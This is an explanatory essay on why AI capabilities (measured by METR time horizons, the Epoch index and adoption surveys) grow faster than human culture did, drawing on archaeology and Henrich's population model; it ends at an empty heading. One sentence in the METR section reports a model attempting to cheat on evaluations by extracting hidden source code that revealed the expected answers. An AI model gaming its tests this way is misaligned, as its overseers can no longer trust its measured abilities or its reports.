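# Why AI capabilities grow so much faster than human culture did

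## What is being compared, and over what periods

Since about 2020, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have gone from finishing short passages of text to writing and debugging software that would take a skilled programmer a working day. Human abilities grew far more slowly. People with brains like ours lived for most of the past 300,000 years without farming or writing. Writers on AI often compare these two histories and ask why AI has advanced so much faster. They are comparing the rise in AI capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, with cultural evolution, meaning the change over time in the knowledge, skills and tools that people learn from one another.

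The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, far older than *Homo sapiens*, which appears in the fossil record about 300,000 years ago. People began to farm about 12,000 years ago and to write a little over 5,000 years ago, and machine industry began to grow rapidly in Britain about 250 years ago. Our species spent about 96 per cent of its history without farming, perhaps partly because populations were small and scattered.

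The best-known figures for AI come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of tests by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR (2026) estimated in January that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives later horizons in round numbers: 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours". From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew more than 270-fold,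 or about eight doublings in three years.

### What the AI figures measure

To find out how long a task takes a person, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The suite holds over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent (a model with tools, working step by step) then makes six attempts at each one. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

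P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t the length of the task in human time, h the horizon, and β a number that fixes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. If β were 1, the model would succeed on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon. So a 16-hour horizon is a statement about difficulty, and it does not mean that the model works unattended for 16 hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. Nor does the 50 per cent mean a coin toss on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

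The measurements are poor at the top of the range. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human times for those are more often guesses, and that the newest models can do nearly all the tasks in it. She still took the result seriously. In January she had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart, it included a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

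The choice of tasks also affects the lower values. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, though the models had not changed. METR (2026) also found, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, that the model's horizon depended heavily on how testers detected and treated its attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

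Whether the horizon carries over to ordinary work is disputed. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because every task is scored automatically, no task involves other agents, few tasks penalize mistakes, and the human times come from a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of this. Its page compares the human standard to a new hire or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project, and adds that agents do substantially worse when the scoring is holistic rather than algorithmic.

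According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13 to 35 per cent. These figures roughly suggest that in October the agents succeeded half the time on tasks of around two hours, whereas METR's chart had shown 16 hours or more since May. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what models do in real research. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete internally with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict. Still, success rates on OpenAI's own tasks at least doubled in seven months, which is fast, and METR reports similar exponential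 trends in other domains, though at very different absolute levels. There is a strong case against reading "16 hours" literally, but a much weaker one against a rapid rise. OpenAI's staff may also have changed the mix of tasks they give to agents.

METR revised its tests again in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new suite adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

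The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, without using human working time. This puts early and recent models on one scale even where no single test suits both. Epoch's tables put GPT-4 at about 126 in March 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The points have no natural unit and the zero is arbitrary, so one can speak of points gained per year, but a score of 167 does not mean "a third more capable" than 126. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT reports the latest rates as 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

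Anthropic may have sped up more than that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's own index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and gives an overall judgment that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the factor. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so for now readers largely have to take METR's word for the doubling. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the frustration of critics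 who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

### How training works

The AI systems in these figures are language models. A language model is a neural network, which computes its output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts with random weights, so the network's output is noise at first.

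During pre-training, a program feeds the network a huge quantity of mostly human-made text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program compares this with the token that really follows. The usual measure of error is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. L is zero if the network was certain and right, and it grows as p shrinks. Calculus then yields, for each weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and the program takes a step that way:

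w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters rules of grammar or a table of chemical elements by hand. Whatever regularities help to predict the text leave their mark on the weights.

A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not yet much good at carrying out a task. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers or actions, a scoring rule rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the solutions. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The *International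 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from this kind of further training after pre-training, and from letting a model use more computing power to produce intermediate steps before it answers.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per weight per token, so training a network with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers have raised training compute steeply from one model to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed until the developers train the model further, and anyone who has the weights can run as many identical copies as the hardware allows.

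### Human and AI timescales

Human ability comes from processes that take very different amounts of time. Biological evolution shaped the brain over millions of years. Cultural evolution built up languages, crops, crafts and sciences over millennia. Every child then has to learn some of this from scratch, which takes around 20 years of schooling and parenting, according to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023).

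AI progress can also be measured over several periods. A training run takes weeks to months. New models follow one another within months. Cotra points out, for example, that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The research field dates from the 1950s, so today's models build on about 70 years of work on algorithms, chips and software.

None of these matches a human process exactly. A training run resembles a childhood in that a single learner starts out ignorant and becomes competent, but evolution has already shaped the structure of an infant's brain, while a network's weights start out random. A succession of models looks more like cultural evolution, because engineers keep what worked. Hendrycks observes that even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse effective network designs, datasets and training environments. The research field is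 itself part of human culture, and the people in it spent 20 years growing up before they could contribute.

The size of the contrast depends on which AI period is compared with which human one. The ratios below come from dividing one period by the other, using 1 to 6 months for a training run and, for successive models, the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview.

| AI process | Human process | AI process compared with human process |
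|---|---|---|
| Research field, about 70 years | One upbringing, about 20 years | 3.5 times longer |
| Successive models, about 3 years | One upbringing, about 20 years | 7 times shorter |
| One training run, 1 to 6 months | One upbringing, about 20 years | 40 to 240 times shorter |
| Research field, about 70 years | Culture since the first farming, about 12,000 years | 170 times shorter |
| Successive models, about 3 years | Culture since the first farming, about 12,000 years | 4,000 times shorter |
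| One training run, 1 to 6 months | Culture since the first farming, about 12,000 years | 24,000 to 144,000 times shorter |
| One training run, 1 to 6 months | Culture since the first modern humans, about 300,000 years | 600,000 to 3.6 million times shorter |

The claim that AI learned in months what took humanity millennia belongs in the bottom two rows. It compares the shortest AI process with a very long human one, and it attributes the work of the whole research field to the training run. The ratio of one person's learning time to one model's training time is in the tens or low hundreds, and it drops to between 10 and 20 if the model's time includes a year or two of preparation and testing. METR's series and Epoch's index both track successive models, so their growth rates don't measure how fast one model learns or how fast the field has moved since the 1950s.

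The periods can also be compared in generations, which Hendrycks argues matter more for evolution than absolute time. The 12,000 years since farming began span 600 human generations of 20 years each, while three years span about 14 models if a new one appears every two and a half months. Measured in generations, the period for human culture is roughly 40 times as long as the one for AI, rather than 4,000 times.

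### The proposed explanations

People usually explain how fast AI capabilities grow by pointing to memory, computing power and focused optimisation. Hendrycks gives a version of this explanation in a paper on a different question, whether natural selection among competing AI systems would favour harmful ones. He writes that computer hardware has "speed, memory, and focus that our brains cannot match".

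He includes under memory an AI that could read every book on a subject within hours and retain nearly all of it. The category also covers copying, since a program can duplicate itself perfectly and without limit, whereas a human child inherits only half of each parent's genome and needs two decades to become a fully functioning adult.

His case for computing power starts with hardware speed. Microprocessors run about a million to a billion times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, a machine would have the equivalent of 11 days of thought for every second a person has. Machines can also add hardware, while the skull limits brain size.

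Hendrycks uses "focus" to mean that an AI can process thousands of inputs at once without needing sleep or losing willpower. The usual explanation also applies the term to training, which adjusts every weight to improve one measurable score, while a person pursues many aims over a lifetime. Hendrycks expects these advantages to appear abruptly. He writes that once software can perform a task at all, it often becomes much better than any human almost immediately, as with the board game Go.

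A fourth candidate explanation is that AI started from knowledge people had already produced. Hendrycks touches on this when he says that language models picked up basic arithmetic and coding by reading the internet, though he uses the example to illustrate abilities that developers did not foresee. It would explain the speed because a model trained on textbooks, proofs and program code does not have to invent algebra before using it. People took more than 5,000 years to accumulate that written record, and those years are not counted in the months of a training run.

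## How the measure and the interval affect apparent speed

All four explanations assume a large difference in speed, but part of that difference comes from how people calculate it. Tools and customs appear to change much faster when measured over a year than over a thousand years. The figures for AI cover a few years, while those for humanity usually cover millennia. The choice of what to measure probably matters even more than the interval.

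### How fast artefacts change

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, tested whether culture changes faster than animals' bodies do, which researchers had mostly taken for granted. He collected 573 rates of change in artefacts, most of them North American, from the archaeological literature and compared them with 503 rates for living and fossil animals. The artefact rates describe dimensions such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pottery walls or the depth of houses dug into the ground.

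He measured both groups in darwins, a unit from evolutionary biology:

r = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Because of the logarithms, growth from 2 to 4 centimetres counts the same as growth from 20 to 40. The unit suits the long timescales of fossils, so changes over short periods give very large numbers. A change of 1 per cent in one year comes to about 10,000 darwins.

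On a simple average, artefacts changed at 4,709 darwins and animals at 3,187. But these averages mix short and long intervals, and in both groups the rate falls as the interval gets longer. For artefacts, the line that best fits the data is

ln r = 1.71 − 0.599 ln Δt

The typical rate is 21,989 darwins when measured over one year and 349 over a thousand years, so the same process looks about 63 times faster over the shorter interval. These rates mean that an artefact's dimensions typically change by 2.2 per cent in one year and by 42 per cent in a thousand. If every yearly change were an increase, an arrowhead 3 centimetres long would be more than 100,000 kilometres long after a thousand years.

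Long intervals average out reversals, such as when potters make the walls of their pots thicker for a few decades and then thinner again. Sizes also tend to stop changing once they suit their purpose, while the interval in the denominator keeps growing. The slope of the line shows roughly how much these effects matter. If a size grew steadily, the rate would be the same over any interval and the slope would be 0. If it went up or down at random each year, the net change would grow with the square root of time, giving a slope of −0.5. If it only fluctuated around a fixed value, the slope would be −1. The artefacts' slope of about −0.6 is close to the random case, perhaps with some pull toward a settled size, though other mixtures of processes could produce the same slope.

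Measured rates of change fall more steeply with the interval for animals than for culture, with a slope of about −0.8. Culture is therefore only 1.5 times as fast as biology over one year but nearly 6 times as fast over a thousand. Perreault found that culture also changes faster per generation.

The interval effect can also create a false impression that cultural change sped up. Archaeologists usually measure change over shorter intervals for recent centuries than for the distant past, and shorter intervals give higher rates. In Perreault's figures, a typical rate from 200 years ago is about 2.7 times as high as one from 10,000 years ago, and he thinks the interval effect explains at least part of this difference.

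Perreault's sample may leave out the fastest changes. When the tools at a site change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the inhabitants changed their habits or other people moved in. He used only cases in which the population seemed to have stayed put, so the true rates over short periods could be higher than his line implies.

### AI progress in darwins

The AI figures can go into the same formula, though the result is only an illustration and not a published finding. Suppose that a time horizon doubles every 207 days for six years, which is slower than the 89 days METR gave for the period since 2024. The rate is

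ln 2 / (207 / 365.25) ≈ 1.22 per year

or about 1.2 million darwins. Perreault's line gives about 7,400 darwins for artefacts over six years, so the horizon grows about 165 times faster. With the thousand-year rate of 349 darwins, the ratio would have been about 3,500. Matching the intervals thus removes a factor of about 21, which is a lot, but it comes nowhere near closing the gap.

The AI figure would probably not fall over longer periods as the artefact figures do. Charts of AI progress usually plot the best model so far, so the line stays level when a company releases a worse one. An archaeologist who plotted only the longest arrowhead yet made would also get a line that never goes down.

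A more serious problem is that the size of an artefact is not a capability. A cooking pot has a roughly ideal wall thickness, and a potter who has found it has good reason to stop changing it. METR, by contrast, picked the time horizon because longer is better, and AI developers work hard to make their models do longer tasks. The artefact rates are therefore very weak evidence of how fast people can improve something when they try.

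Even within traditional cultures, the pace of change depends on which trait is measured. Currie and Mace (2014), in *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, used language family trees to estimate how often 28 traits had changed in 100 Austronesian-speaking societies in island southeast Asia and the Pacific, and in 112 Bantu-speaking societies in Africa. Roofing materials had changed about twice among the Austronesian societies and 5 times among the Bantu ones, while household organisation had changed about 49 and 39 times respectively. In general, traits that deal directly with the environment, such as crops and buildings, changed less than social rules. Currie and Mace suggest that people can easily see whether a roof works and soon drop a bad one, but find it hard to tell which inheritance rule is best. If they are right, slow change in a useful trait can mean that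 people had already found a good solution.

A rate in darwins also depends on the scale used. If a pot keeps its shape while its height and width grow by 1 per cent, it holds about 3 per cent more, so its volume changes three times as fast as its height. Perreault avoided this problem by using only one-dimensional measurements, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 126 to 167 in three and a half years, a rate of about 80,000 darwins, which is a fifteenth of the figure for the time horizon. The index's zero is arbitrary, and if it were moved so that every score was 100 points higher, the rate would drop to about 48,000. The figure of 1.2 million darwins therefore applies only to time horizons, not to AI in general. Perreault himself says it is unclear how his results compare with the performance of modern information technologies.

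Technologies that people were deliberately improving on a single measure are a better comparison. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in 2019. It fell fastest between late 2007 and late 2011, from about $7 million to about $8,000. The table gives these round figures in darwins, which count a fall the same as a rise, and compares each with Perreault's line for the same length of time.

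| Series | Period | Rate in darwins | Typical artefact over the same period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI time horizon, doubling every 207 days | 6 years | 1,220,000 | 7,400 | 165 |
| Cost of sequencing a genome, 2007 to 2011 | 4 years | 1,700,000 | 9,500 | 180 |
| Cost of sequencing a genome, 2001 to 2019 | 18 years | 640,000 | 3,800 | 165 |
| Transistors on a chip, doubling every 2 years | 50 years | 350,000 | 2,100 | 165 |

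The ratios agree so closely partly by luck. Still, other technologies have clearly changed at comparable rates. The time horizon grew about 3.5 times as fast as transistor counts, but sequencing costs changed even faster than the time horizon for four years, and engineers kept up the progress in chips for much longer than AI systems like today's have existed. At METR's recent doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon's rate would be 2.8 million darwins, higher than any in the table, though over only about two years.

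Human culture produced every series in the table, including the one for AI. Most of the 165-fold gap therefore seems to be between engineers trying to improve one number as much as possible and craftspeople making things that already work. Much of the explanation for why AI improves faster than pottery did would also apply to microchips.

### Capability and adoption

The time horizon measures what the best model can do in a test, whereas histories of farming or writing usually describe what large numbers of people did. Some scribes could write more than 5,000 years ago, but most of the world's adults could not read until the twentieth century. If historians judged writing by the first success, as people judge AI, they would leave out the long time it took to spread. For AI, the comparable measure of spread is adoption, the share of people or firms that use it.

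The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In early November 2025, 17.3 per cent said yes, and in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6 per cent did, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8 per cent for early May, so most of the increase came after that. If the average pace continued, the share would double in about 21 months. It can double only twice more before it reaches 100 per cent, whereas a time horizon has no upper limit.

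As with the artefacts, the wording of the measure has a large effect. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". Nathan Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025. When the Bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", the share was over 17 per cent. A chart joining the two series would show more growth from the change of wording than from the previous 20 months.

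The measured level of AI adoption also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) in their jobs, and about 78 per cent of workers worked for employers that used AI in some form. Allen attributes most of the discrepancy to firm size. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of the workers, and they are the heaviest users. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged recent surveys in the Census data and found that about 41 per cent of these large firms used AI by October 2026.

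Many of these users do little with it. Allen cites a survey from November 2025 in which 12 per cent of workers had used generative AI at work every day of the previous week. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57 per cent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 per cent of the small businesses in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Everyone in that survey had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme for entrepreneurs, and one would expect this group to be ahead of the rest, so both figures are probably too high for small businesses in general.

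### The argument that adoption keeps a human pace

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will remain slow however quickly the models improve. They compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades. They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, individuals begin to use the products, and then organisations and laws adapt.

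Every stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, give several examples. A model may manage a task in a test but not reliably enough for a product. Users need time to learn what a product is good for, and in risky fields they have to make sure it is safe. After that, firms have to reorganise and governments may have to change the law. A better model can improve reliability, but it does not change a hospital's procedures or the rules on who is liable for a wrong diagnosis.

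Older technologies fit this pattern. When factories switched to electricity, they had to revamp their production lines to benefit from it. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine (cited in IMF, 2025). At first the industries that used steam were too small to affect the whole economy, and workers had to move into factories.

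An AI trial in 66 firms, cited by the economist Raffaella Sadun, suggests something similar on a small scale. Randomly chosen employees received Microsoft's Copilot assistant and spent 31 per cent less time writing emails, but their time in meetings did not change. A person can change how they write emails without asking anyone, while a meeting involves other people who would have to change too.

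In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that claims that AI is already spreading at record speed confuse deployment, or a company making a capability available, with diffusion, or people coming to use it for something that matters. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the slower growth of services such as Facebook and Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a social network is of little use until one's friends have joined, and that ChatGPT's users in those two months were mostly curious people trying something new. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. Narayanan's slides also cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

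Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the right kind of model automatically. It seems that most people had never picked the better model from a menu. A single product update removed that obstacle within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human habits set the pace.

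The best evidence against them is how quickly the number of users has grown since. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 per cent of individuals in the United States said they used generative AI in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. In Allen's figures, the share of workers who used it daily grew by 32 per cent in the year to November 2025, about as fast as the share who used it at all, so the users are not all people who tried it once. Even the Census series, which is among the least favourable measures, has grown at about 400,000 darwins since November 2025, faster than transistor counts did, though it covers less than a year and started from a low level.

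Counts of users and firms also miss heavy use by a few. In the Census survey, a software company that runs hundreds of AI agents overnight counts the same as a café that uses a chatbot to write its menu. Allen mentions that a few fields, such as software engineering, could by themselves use enough AI to justify the investment in it. AI companies' revenue would reflect such use much better than the number of adopters does, because customers pay more when they use more. If revenue grew quickly while the number of firms using AI grew slowly, existing customers would be finding more for AI to do. This would not prove that the work was worth the money, since a firm can pay for an experiment that fails.

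The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that adoption can be slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous, and that institutions hold it back. But it objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's eventual effects. It argues that a technology can start gradually and still turn out to be unlike any before it.

So far the surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor on how deeply firms have adopted AI, but not on how many people have tried it or how soon they did. Adoption has been much faster than it was for steam but still a good deal slower than the growth in capability. It has doubled every 21 months among American firms, while the time horizon has doubled every 3 to 7 months. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require capabilities to slow down, so a new record on METR's chart is not evidence against it. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be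 wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for anyone outside to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the systems, so a better design can't remove them.

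## Why human knowledge accumulated slowly, and why it later sped up

Early human progress was so slow that it needs explaining as much as the speed of AI does. In 2017 Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, asked on her blog why everything had taken so long. By her dates, people had been "behaviourally modern" for about 50,000 years, yet they had no rope until 28,000 years ago, no wheel until about 4000 BC and no writing until 3000 BC. MetaFilter's *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2024) quotes Grace, who was puzzled that people had apparently gone without rope for "about a thousand lifetimes" when she couldn't see how anyone could want it for a whole day without working out how to make some.

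Her date for rope is too late. Recio's *Rope* lists a fragment of three-ply cord, between 41,000 and 52,000 years old, from Abri du Maras, a rock shelter in France. Plant fibre rots, so rope was probably invented much earlier than the oldest surviving piece. Clay tablets last far better, and writing did take a long time to appear.

### Possible reasons for the delay

Grace followed up with a list of about 30 possible answers, many of them from readers. Several concern missing prerequisites. A chariot, for example, is not much use without roads. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford (2022) argues that an inventor may lack the necessary science, components, materials or manufacturing methods, and that a workable invention still fails if nobody will pay for it. Nobody could build an aeroplane before the internal combustion engine. Craftspeople in ancient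 Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but they had no horses or oxen to pull a cart and, as far as anyone knows, never built one.

Grace also lists poverty and risk. An invention brings benefits later, if at all, and people who live from day to day can't wait for them. A failed experiment with food or shelter can kill. Some inventions would also have been of little use to early people. A band that carries everything it owns has little need to keep accounts, and hunters with plenty of game have little reason to plant crops. The Conversation's *How the extinction of ice age mammals may have forced us* points out that people turned to farming only after mammoths, giant ground sloths and other large animals had disappeared. The climate became warmer and steadier at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

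Other inventions may have died with their inventors. A reader quoted in MetaFilter's *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now* (2018) suggests that people kept useful discoveries within the family, and that many great inventions lasted only a generation or so. This is plausible but almost impossible to check, because a secret that died with its owner leaves nothing for archaeologists to find.

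Finally, inventions may be harder than they look in hindsight. The bow seems obvious today, but the magazine Sapiens argues that people probably invented it only once, in Africa, and that it then spread to South Asia by 48,000 years ago, Europe by 40,000 and the Americas by 12,000. The argument is that one invention requires fewer assumptions than several, and few old bows survive as evidence. By contrast, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of each other, after hundreds of thousands of years in which nobody had farmed. That timing suggests that conditions, rather than the difficulty of the idea, had held farming back. Grace's question probably has no single answer.

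### When people began to build on earlier knowledge

Many animals learn from each other, but their skills stay about as simple from one generation to the next. In cumulative culture, each generation builds on what it learned, until the results exceed anything one person could invent alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* calls this a "ratchet effect".

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) looked for the start of this process in stone tools. They counted the steps in 62 toolmaking methods from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. To learn how many steps someone could manage without inherited knowledge, they also counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, in attempts by people who had never worked flint, and in random flaking. These took between 1 and 6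 steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

Until about 1.8 million years ago, our ancestors' stone tools took 2 to 4 steps to make. Over the next 1.2 million years the maximum rose to 7, barely above what a beginner could manage. By about 600,000 years ago, some tools took as many as 18. Nobody is likely to hit on 18 steps in the right order by luck, so Paige and Perreault conclude that toolmakers were by then building on the work of earlier generations. This date applies only to stone tools. People could have been improving wooden spears or ways of preparing food much earlier, but almost no evidence of that would have survived.

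Early toolmakers do not seem to have repeatedly lost their craft. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African sites from the Oldowan, the first widespread tradition of stone toolmaking, and found no gap long enough to suggest that the knowledge had disappeared. Loss therefore can't explain why the craft hardly grew more complex in the roughly one million years it lasted. But the record would look just as continuous if individuals had kept rediscovering a simple technique for themselves, with little passed from one generation to the next.

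One obstacle may have been that copying helps only when others know something worth copying. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated populations in which bigger brains hold more knowledge but need more food and are harder to give birth to. Knowledge helps groups grow, and larger groups offer more people to learn from, which favours bigger brains. This cycle took off only under a narrow range of conditions. That would fit a very long delay before knowledge began to rise, though a simulation can show only that such a history is possible.

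Cumulative culture is about twice as old as *Homo sapiens*, according to Paige and Perreault's dates. Our species could therefore build on earlier knowledge from the start, but it still took most of its history to start farming.

### Why small populations lose skills

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) proposed that a population's size limits how difficult a skill it can maintain. In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better than that person, through luck or a successful experiment.

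Let z be a person's skill and z_h the skill of the best person, who teaches the others. Each learner's skill comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak is at z_h − α, so a typical learner falls short of the teacher by α, which is larger for harder skills. The spread of the results is β, and a larger β makes it more likely that some learner surpasses the teacher.

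Two properties of the Gumbel distribution give the rest. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, so the new generation's average skill is z_h − α + 0.577β. And the best of N people is expected to be β ln N above the average, so the old generation's average was z_h − β ln N. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives the change per generation:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill improves if Δz is positive and deteriorates if it is negative. Setting Δz to zero gives the population below which the skill declines:

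N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The threshold is about 616 people if α/β is 7, about 1,670 if it is 8, and about 4,550 if it is 9. With α/β at 8, a population of 1,000 loses skill equal to about half of β each generation, while a population of 10,000 gains about 1.8 times β. Nobody can measure α and β for a prehistoric craft, so these numbers only illustrate how the threshold depends on α/β.

The tutorial *Model 9* explains the idea with fishhooks, which are hard to make. If some makers forget the craft or fail to teach it, this matters little when many others have the skill, but a group with only a few makers can lose the craft in one generation.

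### The case of Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 items in their toolkit. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and canoes of sewn bark.

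The clearest evidence that the Tasmanians lost technology comes from bone tools. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. About 3,500 years ago the bone tools disappeared. People had probably used some of them to make warm clothing. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and spread grease on their bare skin, though the climate was cool.

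Fishing is a more doubtful case. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. But one archaeologist has argued that the fish bones came from seals' stomachs, and that the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that people kept leaving seal bones long after the fish bones stopped. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

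Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) puts Tasmania's eighteenth-century population at about 4,000. In Henrich's formula, 4,000 people can maintain any skill with α/β below about 8.9. If they had earlier belonged to a network of, say, 100,000 people, the limit would have been about 12.1. Isolation would have caused skills between these limits to decline slowly, while simpler ones continued to improve. This fits the evidence fairly well, since the Tasmanians made minor improvements to their stone tools during the same period.

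The size of the effect depends on the shape of the curve. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) replaced the Gumbel distribution with a bell curve and tested a drop in population from 5,000 to 2,000. Skills still declined, but less than in Henrich's version. A bell curve has fewer people at the top, so a large population gains less from its best member. The best of 5,000 people is about 0.7 standard deviations better than the best of 2,000 with the Gumbel curve, but only about 0.25 better with the bell curve.

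### Evidence from islands and laboratories

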